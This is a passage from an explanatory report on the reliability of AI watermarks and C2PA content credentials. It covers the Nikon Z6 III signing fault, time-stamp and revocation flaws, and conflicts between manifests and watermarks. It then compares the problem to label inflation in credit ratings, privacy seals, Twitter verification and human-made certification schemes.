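The estimate could be wrong in ways that the margin of error does not cover. If people replaced one word in ten before posting, the estimate would fall from 20% to about 12%. If the key happened to make human writing 50.5% green, a bias too small to matter for a single post, the estimate would rise by about four points. Phan and colleagues also see value in pooling weak signals, but warn that repeated and copied texts can distort the result. Changes in the estimate over time should be more reliable than its level, as long as editing habits stay the same.

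Susser and colleagues also expect this use to weaken the incentive to evade. A student who defeats a detector may avoid a misconduct charge, but gains nothing by hiding AI use if the university only wants to know how much coursework involves AI so that it can redesign its assessments. They expect AI companies to resist less if the law requires them to disclose totals rather than label individual items.

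Whether people leave the marks in depends on their believing that nobody will use the detector against them. A university that uses a detection key to estimate AI use across a thousand essays can use the same key to test a single essay, and it could start punishing students next year even if it only measures this year. Some people would still remove marks for other reasons. A freelancer who removes them because a client might check will lower the platform's estimate of AI use, whatever the platform intends.

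Measurement also needs a representative sample, which often only the platform has, and it misses content from models that add no watermark. Susser and colleagues think marks from a few large AI companies would still cover a significant share of AI content. An overall figure would not help someone decide whether a particular picture of a flooded street is real. Publishing a high figure might, at most, make a platform's readers more careful in general.

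### What a removable mark still does

Zhang and colleagues accept that weak watermarks have uses. Such marks can at least identify content that people copy without changing it. People who don't know about a mark, or have no reason to care, will leave it in place, and light editing of a long text often leaves enough of the mark to detect.

People who want to remove the mark face extra cost and delay, which Susser and colleagues call friction. This friction matters more when each item earns less. The illustrator who gained $10 by spending 10 cents would hardly notice it, but a content farm that gains five cents from each unmarked post would lose money if removal cost 10 cents per post. Automation can lower that cost, but each post still takes some computing time and may come out worse.

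High volume also gives a platform more evidence. Suppose an account publishes 100 watermarked posts of 100 words and replaces one word in five each time. A single post then has an average *z* of about 0.7, which is too low to be useful evidence. Together, the 100 posts have a *z* of about 6.6, far above even the strict limit that Dao and colleagues recommend. The account's operator could avoid this by rewriting every post completely or by spreading the posts over many accounts, but both take more work. Extra work is much less of a deterrent to someone with one forged video of a politician, because there is only one file to clean and the gain may justify weeks of effort.

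## Forged and stolen credentials

Removing an AI mark leaves a picture with no label, and most genuine pictures also reach readers unlabeled. A forger who wants readers to believe the picture is a photograph also needs a claim of authenticity. Forgers rarely have to break a signature's cryptography to get one, because there are easier ways to obtain a misleading credential.

Someone may steal a signing key, or get a device to use its key on the wrong content. A legitimate signer may sign a false statement. A genuine record may accompany misleading content, such as a staged scene or an old flood captioned with today's date. Someone may also put an AI mark on a real photograph so that people dismiss it.

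| False credential | Does the signature check pass? | What could expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen or misused key | Yes, unless the tool knows that the issuer has revoked the certificate | A report of the theft or fault |
| True signature on a false statement | Yes | Evidence that does not come from the signer, such as a watermark |
| Genuine record with misleading content | Yes, and rightly | Other accounts of the event |
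| AI mark on a real photograph | Yes, if an AI editing tool signed it; a watermark has no signature to check | The original file and its own record |

The check passes so often because it tests only whether anyone has changed the file or the statements since signing. As *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) points out, the check cannot reveal events that nobody recorded. Better cryptography would help only with the first problem in the table, and even that is hard to fix, as the best-documented case shows.

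### The Nikon Z6 III

On 27 August 2025, Nikon released software that let its Z6 III camera sign photographs under the C2PA standard. About a week later, the photographer Adam Horshack showed that the camera's multiple-exposure mode, which merges several pictures into one, would sign a picture taken with a camera that had no C2PA support. He did this without removing the signing key from the camera or, according to heise online's *Nikon struggles with security problems in photo authentication*, breaking the camera's cryptography.

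PetaPixel's *Nikon Suspends C2PA Functionality on the Z6 III Due to Authentication Issue* (2025) reported that Nikon announced on 5 September that it had suspended the signing service, without describing the fault. The suspension only stopped new users from getting certificates, so a camera that already had one could keep signing until its owner next connected it to Nikon's cloud service. Within weeks, Horshack had a validly signed AI image of a pug flying an airliner. The image was an exact digital copy of the AI file, not a photograph of a screen.

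Later that month, Nikon told registered users that it would invalidate every certificate issued since the launch, according to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025). This was the right decision, but honest owners' photographs lost their proof of origin along with the forgeries, since Nikon presumably could not tell who else had used the fault.

Revocation also works only if verification tools check for it. C2PA's software kit included code for this, but the available tools did not run it by default. When someone forced the check, Horshack's images correctly failed. Other verification sites continued to accept them, according to heise online's *Photo news*. Horshack asked the developers of one tool to change its default setting and said that Nikon had done everything it could.

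The problem lasted into 2026. In *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) date Nikon's revocation of the certificate to November 2025. Months later, they checked the signed AI image with two C2PA-certified tools. Adobe's tool reported the signature as valid and Verifieddit reported it as invalid, but neither mentioned the revocation.

Revocation limits how many forgeries a forger can spread the cost of one successful attack over. Suppose a forger spends $2,500 on a camera with this kind of fault. If the manufacturer revokes the certificate after 100 forgeries and every tool applies the revocation, each forgery has cost $25. If the tools ignore the revocation and the forger signs 10,000 pictures, each costs 25 cents.

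### Five goals for a provenance system

The Nikon test was part of what Golaszewski and colleagues describe as the first comprehensive independent security analysis of C2PA. Most of the team came from the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, and one member was a researcher at the US National Security Agency. They examined version 2.2 of the standard, a selection of checking tools and the programme that certifies products. They found that C2PA offers only two security guarantees and argued that any such system needs three more.

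| Goal | Who set it | Main fault found |
|---|---|---|
| Tools detect tampering with the signed statements | C2PA | Tools accept revoked certificates |
| Tools detect changes to the protected parts of the file | C2PA | Tools accept revoked certificates |
| The signing device and the checking tool agree on the time of signing | Golaszewski and colleagues | Someone can replace the time-stamp |
| Tools agree on whether a record is valid | Golaszewski and colleagues | Tools contradict each other |
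| Tools detect a change to any part of the file | Golaszewski and colleagues | The standard leaves some parts unprotected |

Golaszewski and colleagues studied the design itself using formal methods, reasoning about a mathematical model of the system instead of trying attacks one by one. The study's keywords include CPSA, a program for analysing security protocols. A CPSA user describes the messages each participant sends and receives, and states what an attacker cannot do, such as guess a private key. The program then searches for every essentially different way the exchange could go. If the camera and the checking tool can finish with different values for something they should agree on, the design has a flaw, however well programmers implement it.

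The analysis found such a flaw in the time-stamp, which an outside authority supplies to show that a signature existed at a certain time. The stamp refers to the signature, but the signed data doesn't refer to the stamp, so somebody can swap it for another. When the researchers did this, C2PA tools displayed the altered dates without a warning. An honest authority stamps only the current time, so a swap presumably makes a picture look newer than it is, not older. That would help someone pass off a picture of a five-year-old flood as one taken this morning.

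### Revoked certificates and unprotected data

C2PA made revocation checks optional out of concern for privacy. It allows tools to check a certificate only by asking the issuer about it, which can reveal to the issuer that someone is examining a file from that signer. Golaszewski and colleagues would prefer tools to download a list of all revoked certificates, which reveals much less, but the standard forbids such lists.

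Privacy is also a weaker reason to skip the check than it first appears, because public checking sites already receive the whole file, its provenance data and the user's internet address (McCollum, 2026, *Privacy and security challenges of content provenance and authenticity systems*). Even a check that ran on the user's own device contacted a server every minute during the session.

C2PA also takes this approach so that a photographer whose key leaks today doesn't lose ten years of honest records. In its security guidance for version 2.0, C2PA lets signing software record a certificate's status when it signs, and says that a manifest can be validated indefinitely even if the certificate later expires or its issuer revokes it. This makes sense for a theft with a known date, but it doesn't help with the Z6 III, because the fault was there from the start and every certificate was in good standing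 when the camera used it.

The promise that credentials would stay valid indefinitely has also failed in practice. An image from a C2PA pilot run by Arizona's Secretary of State passed its check in January 2025 and failed a year later, although the file had not changed. Golaszewski and colleagues attribute such failures partly to expired certificates, and note that US law requires officials to keep election records for 22 months. A reader who sees only "invalid" cannot easily tell a genuine record that has stopped working from a forged one.

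C2PA lets a signing device exclude some data from the hash so that people can later delete a sensitive location without breaking the signature. But this also lets anyone change the location. The researchers altered the GPS coordinates in a photo from Google's Pixel 10 Pro, and a certified tool displayed the false location without detecting the change. They suggest using additional signatures so that people can delete the data but not replace it.

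### How serious the faults are

The researchers found that C2PA misses all five goals, but three of those goals are their own. The failure that defeats all five at once is the acceptance of revoked certificates, which an attacker can exploit only with a compromised key. Without one, changing the pixels of a signed photograph still breaks the hash. The researchers describe the underlying cryptography as battle-tested and blame the way C2PA has put it together.

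But the Z6 III shows that compromised credentials are a real problem, and tools can give contradictory results even without an attack. Golaszewski and colleagues found that tools could disagree even about whether an image was AI-generated. They conclude that nobody should yet rely on C2PA for journalism, legal evidence or financial disclosures. That seems right when a file's date, place or continued validity matters, but a newsroom can still use a record as one piece of evidence among several.

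Version 2.3 of the C2PA standard, from January 2026, and the Pixel 10 Pro include some of the changes the researchers suggested. Version 2.4, from April, addressed none of their remaining concerns, and they still judge that versions 2.2 to 2.4 meet none of the five goals. C2PA does not appear to have published a detailed reply. Its strongest defence is probably that it never promised three of the goals, but the finding on revocation undermines the two it did promise.

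### A human record and an AI watermark in one file

A false credential can also come from software that works as designed. Suppose a social media site strips the manifest from a watermarked AI image. Someone then brightens the image in an editor that supports C2PA and saves it. The editor signs a new manifest that lists the edit but does not mention AI, even though the pixels still carry the AI watermark.

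*Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (Nemecek, He and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "Integrity Clash" for a file whose valid manifest presents it as human work but whose watermark identifies it as AI-generated. The manifest and the watermark each pass verification because the two checks are independent.

To demonstrate this, the researchers generated 500 images, gave each a watermark developed by Meta and signed two versions of it. In one version's manifest they declared that the image came from an AI model, and in the other's they declared only an edit in a photo editor. When they submitted both versions of an image to the public Content Credentials checking site, it labelled the first as AI-generated and the second as edited by a person. The only warning was about an unrecognised issuer, because the researchers had made their own certificate.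 They expect a certificate from a recognised issuer to remove that warning, but did not test this.

Nemecek and colleagues' claim that the standard does not require signers to disclose AI origins is too broad. Under C2PA's implementation guidance, a tool that creates new content must also state what kind of source the content came from. The misleading manifest avoided this requirement by declaring an edit instead of a creation. An AI generator that signed such a manifest would break the rules, but a photo editor that opened a file with no history might sign one innocently. The researchers suggest requiring signing software to check for watermarks before it signs.

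They also tested a simple remedy, reading both signals and comparing them. The watermark hides 256 bits, and their detector counts an image as marked if it recovers at least 75% of them. Bit accuracy averaged 50% for unmarked images, the rate expected by chance, and 99.9% for marked ones. No marked image fell below 90% after compression, cropping or a simulated screenshot. The combined check classified all 3,500 test images correctly.

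The researchers got that perfect score under favourable conditions, because they chose a very robust watermark, knew exactly what to look for and did not try to remove it. If a forger strips the watermark before obtaining the false manifest, the combined check finds a valid human record and nothing to contradict it. Removal tools therefore threaten authenticity claims as well as AI marks. Nemecek and colleagues consider this kind of forgery more dangerous than the clash itself.

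In early 2026, the researchers knew of no service that compared the two signals. OpenAI's public checking page now looks for both, so a careful user could notice if they conflict in an image from OpenAI. Checking other companies' images would require those companies' detectors. A conflict does not show which signal is wrong, and *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* treats it as a reason to investigate rather than a verdict.

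### Organic grain with genuine certificates

Food certifiers have faced a similar problem, because an organic label also describes how something was made, which buyers can't tell from the product itself. Randy Constant, a Missouri farmer, sold more than $142 million worth of grain between 2010 and 2017, most of it falsely described as organic. Much of it was fed to animals whose meat and eggs were then sold as organic. He pleaded guilty to wire fraud in 2018, and a federal court in Iowa sentenced him to just over ten years in prison in 2019.

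Some of Constant's fields were organic, so he did not need to forge a certificate. An inspector who visited those fields and read the farm's records could properly approve them. Constant committed fraud by selling conventional grain, sometimes mixed with organic grain, as though it had grown in those fields, and buyers who asked for a certificate received a real one. Testing offered little protection, because a laboratory may detect pesticide residues or genetically modified beans but cannot confirm that a farmer followed organic rules all season.

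People in the grain trade became suspicious, and federal criminal investigators, not the annual inspections, ended the scheme. Because a field can produce only so much grain, anyone with both the sales figures and the certified acreage could have compared them, but each buyer saw only its own purchases. Since March 2024, US organic rules have required inspectors to check that the quantities a business sells as organic match what it grew or bought.

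The Nikon certificates had the same weakness. A genuine credential covered images that had come from somewhere else, and checking the credential alone could not reveal this. Counting signatures might help with photographs too, since a photographer is probably not using a camera that signs thousands of pictures an hour. But Google gives every Pixel photo its own key so that outsiders cannot link one owner's pictures. McCollum reports that the Maryland team could still link images from the same device through other details in their manifests, so phone owners may lose some privacy without getting the fraud check.

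### Making real pictures look fake

Young and colleagues use the term "reversal attack" for a deception that makes real content look synthetic or synthetic content look real. For example, someone can make a trivial AI edit to a real photograph so that it gets an accurate but damaging AI label. They can also leave the photograph unaltered and use an image generator to make a close imitation of it. When a detector correctly identifies the imitation as AI-generated, they present that result as proof that the original is fake.

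A forger could also copy an AI watermark onto a real picture. Young and colleagues do not rate watermarks as resistant to forgery, and Nemecek and colleagues cite studies that copied watermarks this way in attacks on open-source watermarking tools. A news photograph with a valid camera manifest and a planted AI watermark would produce an Integrity Clash in which the manifest is true and the watermark is false. If a platform always trusted the watermark over the manifest, a politician caught on a genuine recording could easily discredit the recording by adding a watermark to it.

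The best defence against claims that a real picture is fake is a signature made at the moment of capture. Young and colleagues regard a signature on the original file as the only trustworthy protection against such claims. Someone whose phone does not sign photos has to rely on witnesses, other footage or the original file's ordinary metadata, which anyone can edit.

To resist reversal attacks, Young and colleagues at Microsoft want checking tools to show the public mainly high-confidence results. These require a trusted signer and a matching hash, whether the manifest is still attached or a watermark has led to a stored copy. Even then, the team would vouch for the truth of the signed statements only when a trusted company both generates and signs the content in a secure online service. This condition suits AI images much better than photographs, so the strongest results are available for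 AI marks, not for the authenticity claims that forgers most want.

For cameras, they recommend a secure enclave, a protected area of the hardware where the device's owner cannot interfere with the key or the signing program. They add that the designer must protect whatever enters the enclave. The Z6 III failed at a comparable point, when the wrong picture reached the signing step even though the key remained safe.

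Two of their other defences depend on how quickly other people act and how well the standard works. If someone signs an AI image as a photograph with a stolen certificate, a careful tool will reject it only after somebody has reported the theft and the trust list's maintainers have responded. If someone changes the date in ordinary metadata, the tool ignores the change because it is unsigned. Three months later, Golaszewski and colleagues reported a time-stamp flaw that weakens this second defence, because tools can also display a false date from a validly signed file.

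### The cryptographic weaknesses announced in December 2026

None of these deceptions requires a forger to sign without access to somebody's key. The assumption that forgers can't do so became less safe on 5 December 2026, when Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses lay in the underlying mathematics and were not an immediate threat to the public. They did not name the algorithms or publish their methods.

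Three days earlier, US agencies had said that discoveries by AI companies affected "some cryptographic systems currently in use" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid but declined to identify the algorithms (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*).

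So nobody outside a small group knows whether the weaknesses affect C2PA signatures. C2PA's signature methods are public. Documentation for its software kit, in docs.rs' *Enum c2pa::SigningAlg*, lists seven: three versions of ECDSA, three of RSA, and Ed25519. A page for a later release, docs.rs' *Cryptographic library support*, lists the same seven. ECDSA and Ed25519 rely on elliptic curves, and RSA relies on the difficulty of factoring large numbers. None is among the post-quantum standards, which Anthropic and OpenAI say are unaffected.

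The official advice offers only a weak hint. The NSA responded by urging operators of the most sensitive government networks to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to replace elliptic-curve methods and RSA. But governments already wanted that change because of quantum computers. The weaknesses might affect encryption rather than signatures, apply only to certain key sizes, or make an attack easier without making it practical.

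If someone did find a practical attack on one of the seven methods, a forger could sign in the name of any camera maker, newspaper or AI company that used that method, and no one would have a theft to report. C2PA would have to withdraw the method, because revoking individual certificates would not be enough. Manufacturers would have to give devices new keys and perhaps new hardware.

Old photographs would be affected too. A checking tool could not tell a genuine signature from 2025 from a forgery made after the break, unless a trustworthy time-stamp showed that the signature existed before then. The time-stamp would also need a signature that the attack could not forge. A news agency could protect its archive by adding post-quantum signatures or time-stamps while the old ones are still reliable, but the seven methods in C2PA's software kit do not yet allow this within the standard.

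## How labels are handed out too freely

Label inflation means giving out a label so widely or loosely that readers learn little from it. A forger doesn't need to steal a signing key if the issuer will give its label to almost anybody. An approval such as "verified" or "human-made" inflates when the certifier, the body that decides who may carry it, accepts applicants who don't deserve it. Applicants often pay for approvals, so the certifier loses money each time it refuses one. A warning such as "made with AI" inflates when it appears on content that hardly needs one. Leaving a warning off can lead to a lawsuit or a scandal, while adding a needless one has almost no downside for the issuer.

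Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, uses the rules of probability to show that a certificate should raise a buyer's confidence only if deserving applicants get it more often than undeserving ones. Suppose 50 of 100 prints are human-made and the rest are AI-made. If the certifier approves all the human-made prints and 10 AI prints, a certified print has an 83% chance of being human-made. If it approves 40 AI prints instead, the chance falls to 56%, close to the 50% chance for a print picked at random. If it approved AI prints at a higher rate than human-made ones, buyers should avoid certified prints.

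### Why a certifier may tell buyers very little

Lizzeri (1999), in *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries*, studied a certifier that learns the quality of goods and then chooses what to reveal. He found that in many markets a monopoly certifier does best by revealing only whether quality is above some minimal standard.

Suppose 100 sellers each have one item, with values spread evenly from $0 to $10. If the certifier reveals exact values, its most profitable fee is $2.50. Only the 50 sellers whose items are worth more than $5 pay it, because the others earn more by selling uncertified at $2.50, the average value of an uncertified item. The certifier earns $125. Now suppose it gives everyone the same certificate, and buyers treat an item without one as worthless. Certified items sell for the overall average of $5, so all 100 sellers will pay almost that much for a certificate.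 The certifier earns nearly $500, even though the certificate gives buyers no information about an item's value.

The trick works only if buyers are deeply suspicious of uncertified goods. Few readers are that suspicious of unlabelled pictures, so certifiers of online content don't have this power yet. They would gain it if a large platform or a picture agency refused anything without a particular certificate.

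A certifier can also have innocent reasons for issuing only a pass mark. *Coarse Grades* argues that a certifier trying to inform the public may hide exact scores because middling applicants would otherwise stay away. Its example is the voluntary US Energy Star label, which shows only that an appliance met a standard, while the compulsory EnergyGuide label shows how much energy the appliance uses. Albano and Lizzeri (2001), in *Strategic Certification and Provision of Quality*, found that sellers who can choose their quality make better goods when even a self-interested certifier is present, though not as good as if buyers could see quality for themselves.

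Lizzeri also showed that competition between certifiers can lead them to reveal everything, because a rival can attract the best sellers by offering to distinguish them from the rest. But he assumes that certifiers keep to the disclosure rule they commit to, and competition looks much less helpful once they can distort what they report.

### Shopping for a good rating

Credit rating agencies grade bonds by how likely they are to be repaid, and the companies that issue the bonds usually pay for the ratings. *The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010) models an agency that receives an imperfect signal of an investment's quality and proposes a rating. The issuer pays only if it wants the rating published, and otherwise it can try another agency. Some investors allow for these incentives, but a generous rating is still worth buying because others take ratings at face value.

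An agency that rates an investment highly and then sees it default loses some of its reputation, and with it future business. Inflating a rating therefore pays when

**extra fee > chance of exposure × cost to reputation.**

Suppose a generous rating of a weak investment earns a rating agency an extra $1 million, but a default would lose it $8 million in later business. If the chance of default is 10%, the expected loss is $800,000 and the agency gains by inflating the rating. If the chance is 20%, the expected loss is $1.6 million and the agency does better by rating honestly. Bolton and colleagues therefore expect most inflation in boom years, when defaults are rare and more investors are trusting. They also expect agencies to give more generous ratings to large and repeat customers. Losing one could be expensive because a few firms can account for most of the business. In a sample of deals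 in securities backed by subprime mortgages, 12 firms arranged 80%.

In Bolton and colleagues' model, two rating agencies often serve investors worse than one, because the issuer can get two ratings and publish only the better one. Similarly, an artist rejected by one "human-made" labeling scheme can apply to another without buyers learning of the rejection. If the issuer pays the agency in advance, whatever the rating, the agency has no reason to inflate it, but the issuer can still shop around. Bolton and colleagues would therefore also require agencies to disclose every rating they produce. They acknowledge that an agency paid in advance might put less effort into rating accurately, so someone would need to oversee its methods.

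### When reputation restrains a certifier

Rating agencies answer that nobody would pay for ratings known to be unreliable. This is a serious argument, but it requires that mistakes come to light, that people connect them with the certifier, and that the lost business outweigh the fees already earned. Bond ratings largely meet the first two conditions, because both the default and the earlier rating are public. A "human-made" certificate on a novel meets them poorly, because a false one may never lead to anything readers notice.

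Even a certifier that values its reputation may damage it deliberately. Bolton and colleagues describe a model by Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet in which a rating agency rates honestly until investors trust it, then collects fees for inflated ratings, and later repeats the cycle.

A damaged reputation doesn't necessarily make an agency stricter either. *Reputations and credit ratings* (Baghai and Becker, 2020) examines what happened after a procedural mistake shut Standard & Poor's out of much of the market for rating securities backed by commercial mortgages. Most of these securities had ratings from several agencies, so the study could compare the agencies' standards. Standard & Poor's became more lenient than its rivals and won back part of its business. The issuers who chose the agency apparently rewarded leniency, regardless of what investors would have preferred.

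### Triple-A mortgage debt

The ratings of mortgage securities before 2008 are an expensive example of inflated approvals. According to a statement at the US financial crisis inquiry, reported in HuffPost's *FCIC Testimony*, Moody's rated 9,029 mortgage securities triple-A in 2006, more than 30 every working day. At the time of the hearing, only four American corporations had that rating from Moody's. Those 2006 securities were worth $869 billion, and Moody's later downgraded 83% of them.

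The combined revenue of the three largest rating agencies rose from less than $3 billion in 2002 to more than $6 billion in 2007, with most of the growth coming from complex securities, according to a statement from the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee. Money and Banking's *Credit ratings and conflicts of interest* describes research by Cornaggia and colleagues on three decades of Moody's ratings. Between 2000 and 2008, complex securities were Moody's largest source of revenue, and they defaulted unusually often compared with other bonds of the same grade.

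Downgrades alone don't prove that anyone inflated the ratings, because an honest agency with a poor model of the housing market would also have been badly wrong. *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (Griffin and Tang, 2012) provides better evidence by comparing one leading agency's ratings with the output of the agency's own model. It examines 916 collateralised debt obligations, which are bundles of debt divided into safer and riskier slices. The agency frequently made the triple-A slice larger than its model justified, and it made the largest increases where the model had allowed the smallest triple-A slices. The bundles with the largest adjustments later suffered the worst downgrades.

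Issuers may also have shopped for the most generous rating agency. *The Credit Rating Crisis* offers suggestive evidence of this, finding that slices rated by only one agency were more likely to have been downgraded by January 2008.

### Privacy seals on untrustworthy websites

TRUSTe charged websites up to $7,999 a year for a seal meant to show that they had good privacy practices. Edelman compared TRUSTe's member list with ratings from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software tested websites. The software gave each site a new email address to see how much junk mail followed, and installed the site's downloads on a separate virtual computer to look for spyware. Edelman sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

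| Popular websites | Sites rated | Untrustworthy |
|---|---|---|
| With the TRUSTe seal | 924 | 5.4% |
| Without the TRUSTe seal | 528,457 | 2.5% |
| With the BBBOnLine privacy seal | 287 | 1.0% |

In Edelman's test, 0.38% of untrustworthy sites had TRUSTe's seal, compared with 0.17% of trustworthy ones. Sites with seals tend to be more complicated, which gives them more ways to fail an automated check. But when Edelman looked only at sites with downloads or sign-up forms, certified sites were still more likely to be untrustworthy.

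TRUSTe's members had also become less trustworthy. None of the 61 sites certified in July 1998 was untrustworthy, compared with 3.4% of the 1,554 certified in January 2006. Edelman judged the earlier members by their later behaviour, so this trend is less certain than the comparison in the table. He suggests that respectable founding members gave the seal a good reputation, and that worse sites then paid to benefit from it. TRUSTe did little to stop them, relying mainly on applicants' own assessments and users' complaints. It had revoked two certificates in ten years, and it decided that none of 3,416 complaints required a member to change anything.

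TRUSTe (2006) disputed an early version of the study. It said that 12% of applicants failed and that every successful applicant had to make changes first. It also objected that SiteAdvisor was not an authority on privacy. This objection is partly fair, because a site could send its users hundreds of emails a week without breaking TRUSTe's rules, but visitors who saw the seal presumably thought it covered such practices. TRUSTe also replied that, of the four bad sites Edelman had named, two were no longer in the programme and one had never been certified and was on the member list by mistake.

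The US consumer regulator, the FTC (2015), later settled a complaint that TRUSTe had skipped more than 1,000 of its promised annual rechecks between 2006 and 2013. TRUSTe agreed to pay $200,000, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Regulators say Web privacy firm Truste deceived consumers* (2014). In its defence, the company said it had skipped fewer than 10% of its rechecks, according to the law firm Winston & Strawn. Twenty-six annual fees of $7,999 would have covered the payment.

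BBBOnLine examined applicants more closely and required them to belong to a local Better Business Bureau. Only three of 287 sites were bad, so its better record could be partly luck. Its strictness limited its growth. It had a backlog, issued just 631 privacy certificates and eventually closed the programme to new applicants.

### Changing who picks and pays the auditor

These examples suggest that payment by applicants corrupts certifiers, but there could be other explanations. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat that does more to rule these out. The researchers worked with the state's pollution regulator, which required certain factories to hire a private auditor every year. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper one cost roughly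 40,000 at a typical textile plant, so some auditors were probably inventing their readings.

The researchers randomly assigned about half of 473 factories to a new system, in which they chose each factory's auditor at random and paid the auditor 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineers from independent colleges repeated 20% of the readings without warning. In the second year, the researchers also linked pay to accuracy, so the most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

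Under the old system, 29% of the auditors' reports falsely showed pollution within the legal limit, often just below it. The new system cut such false reports by 80%. Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from hiring better people. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* reports that factory emissions also fell by 28% and that the state adopted random assignment in 2015.

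Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package and can't say how much each one contributed. They think the parts depend on one another. Without rechecks, for example, a factory could still bribe an auditor it had not chosen. Rechecks were possible because a second engineer could take another sample from the same chimney. The regulator also had power over factories. In the year before the study began, it had cut off utilities to about a tenth of the factories in the study. A label for online content would similarly need something that can be measured again and somebody willing to act on the result.

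### Twitter's blue check

Twitter introduced its blue check in 2009 to show that it had confirmed the identity of a well-known account holder. The check was free, and by 2022 about 400,000 accounts had one. In November 2022, soon after Elon Musk bought the company, Twitter began selling the check to anyone for $7.99 a month. Within days, a paid account posing as the drug maker Eli Lilly announced that insulin was now free. Twitter paused sales, resumed them in December with some added screening, and removed most of the old free checks the following April.

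Musk argued that a fee would make large networks of fake accounts too expensive, and at $8 a month, 10,000 of them would cost about $80,000. But an impersonator needs only one account, and pays the same $8 as the person being impersonated. The fee therefore fails the separating condition here, because a false claim must cost more than an honest one.

In October 2023, NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, examined 250 of the most popular posts spreading false or unproven claims about the war between Israel and Hamas. Accounts with the check had written 74% of them, so the check offered readers no protection. The figure doesn't prove that subscribers were less honest than other users, because the platform, by then called X, also showed their posts to more people.

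In December 2025, the European Commission fined X €120 million for three breaches of the EU's Digital Services Act, one of which concerned its blue checkmark. The law doesn't require platforms to verify users, but the Commission found that X deceived people by calling accounts "verified" without meaningfully checking who was behind them. X could have avoided that problem by selling the same features under a badge that said "subscriber".

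### What C2PA's conformance programme checks

C2PA now approves which products may sign Content Credentials under its official trust list. C2PA (2025) describes the earlier list as unofficial and internally maintained. According to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Raising the bar for trust*, the coalition soft-launched its conformance programme in June 2025 and planned to keep an interim list running until the end of that year to avoid disrupting existing products.

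To get a product onto C2PA's public list, the maker of a camera or editing program fills in a form, submits the product's security arrangements for assessment and signs a legal agreement. Trust over IP's *The C2PA Conformance Program* (2025) reports that the assessment would at first rely on applicants' own statements, with independent confirmation to come later. Two of the four planned assurance levels were available at the start.

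C2PA tells the public that approved products meet "stringent technical and security requirements". Golaszewski and colleagues studied version 0.1 of its approval programme and concluded in 2026 that it certifies products "without technical review or defined requirements". They say that nobody examines the source code or tests whether the product works as claimed, and that the programme sets no security requirements for the tools that check credentials. These gaps may help explain why approved tools gave them contradictory results for the same file.

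Supporters describe a stricter process. Young and colleagues say that since version 2.3 of the standard, the programme has defined and enforced security levels for signing certificates. DigiCert (2026) says a product must pass a technical and security evaluation and show that it protects its keys. DigiCert sells services for Content Credentials, so it benefits if customers think approval is hard to get.

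The two sides are partly discussing different products. Security levels apply to the cameras and programs that sign files, while the complaint about missing requirements concerns the tools that read them. They may also mean different things by "evaluation", since someone can carefully review an applicant's documents without testing its camera. Golaszewski and colleagues repeated their criticism in April 2026, after version 2.3 had appeared, and asked for independent security audits of certified products.

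C2PA has a conflict of interest similar to a rating agency's, because large companies on its steering committee also make products that need its approval. It has less reason to chase fees, since it exists to spread the standard, but that goal gives it another reason to be lenient, because every product it rejects makes Content Credentials less common. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *The State of Content Authenticity in 2026* argues that the programme earns confidence through "verifiable behavior". Outsiders can test this by buying an approved camera and trying to make it sign a false picture. The coalition could copy Gujarat by choosing testers at random, paying them from a common fund and retesting a fifth of approved products without warning.

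### Certificates for human work

Schemes that certify human-made books and art have a harder job, because a finished work seldom contains proof of who made it.

The Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation, launched its "Human Authored" mark in January 2025. An author registers a book and signs a statement that a person wrote the text, apart from minor help such as spelling and grammar checks. Books By People, a British company, certifies publishers after asking about their working practices and sampling their books. Not By AI offers badges for writing, art and other media to anyone who judges their own work to be at least 90% human-made. Cara, a portfolio site for artists, bans AI-generated images and uses a detector to look for them, but issues no certificate.

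| Scheme | What it checks | Who pays | Main penalty for a false claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human Authored | The author's signed statement | Free to members at launch | Loss of the mark, and possible trademark action |
| Books By People | The publisher's practices and a sample of books | The publisher | Loss of certification |
| Not By AI | Nothing before use | Free for personal use; businesses pay | Loss of permission to use the badge |
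| Cara | Uploaded images, with an AI detector | Free to join | Removal of the image |

The Authors Guild has little financial reason to approve false claims, since it doesn't depend on a fee for each book. But a dishonest author can sign the statement in a few minutes, just as an honest one can. The Guild can use its trademark to take legal action over a false claim, but it first has to learn that the claim is false. Careless authors sometimes reveal that they used AI. In 2025, readers found instructions to a chatbot left in the text of several published romance novels, though a more careful author would have removed them.

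Books By People checks more, but it has the same conflict of interest as the rating agencies, because the publishers it assesses are its customers. If it sampled books with AI detectors, which sometimes flag human writing, it would have to decide which flags to believe, and it would be tempted to side with publishers to keep their business. A certifier could reduce the problem by collecting the fee before the check, keeping it whatever the result, and publishing its refusals.

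The schemes also define human work differently. Under Not By AI's rule, a 300-page novel could include 30 pages written by a chatbot, which the Authors Guild wouldn't allow. A reader who sees several similar badges can't be expected to remember which is which, and an author has a reason to choose the easiest one to get.

### Warnings on almost everything

California voters approved Proposition 65 in 1986. It requires businesses with at least ten employees to warn people before exposing them to chemicals the state has listed as causing cancer or reproductive harm. The list now has about 900 entries. A business that fails to warn can face penalties of up to $2,500 a day for each violation, and private citizens can sue and keep a quarter of the penalty. In court, the business has to prove the exposure was too small to need a warning.

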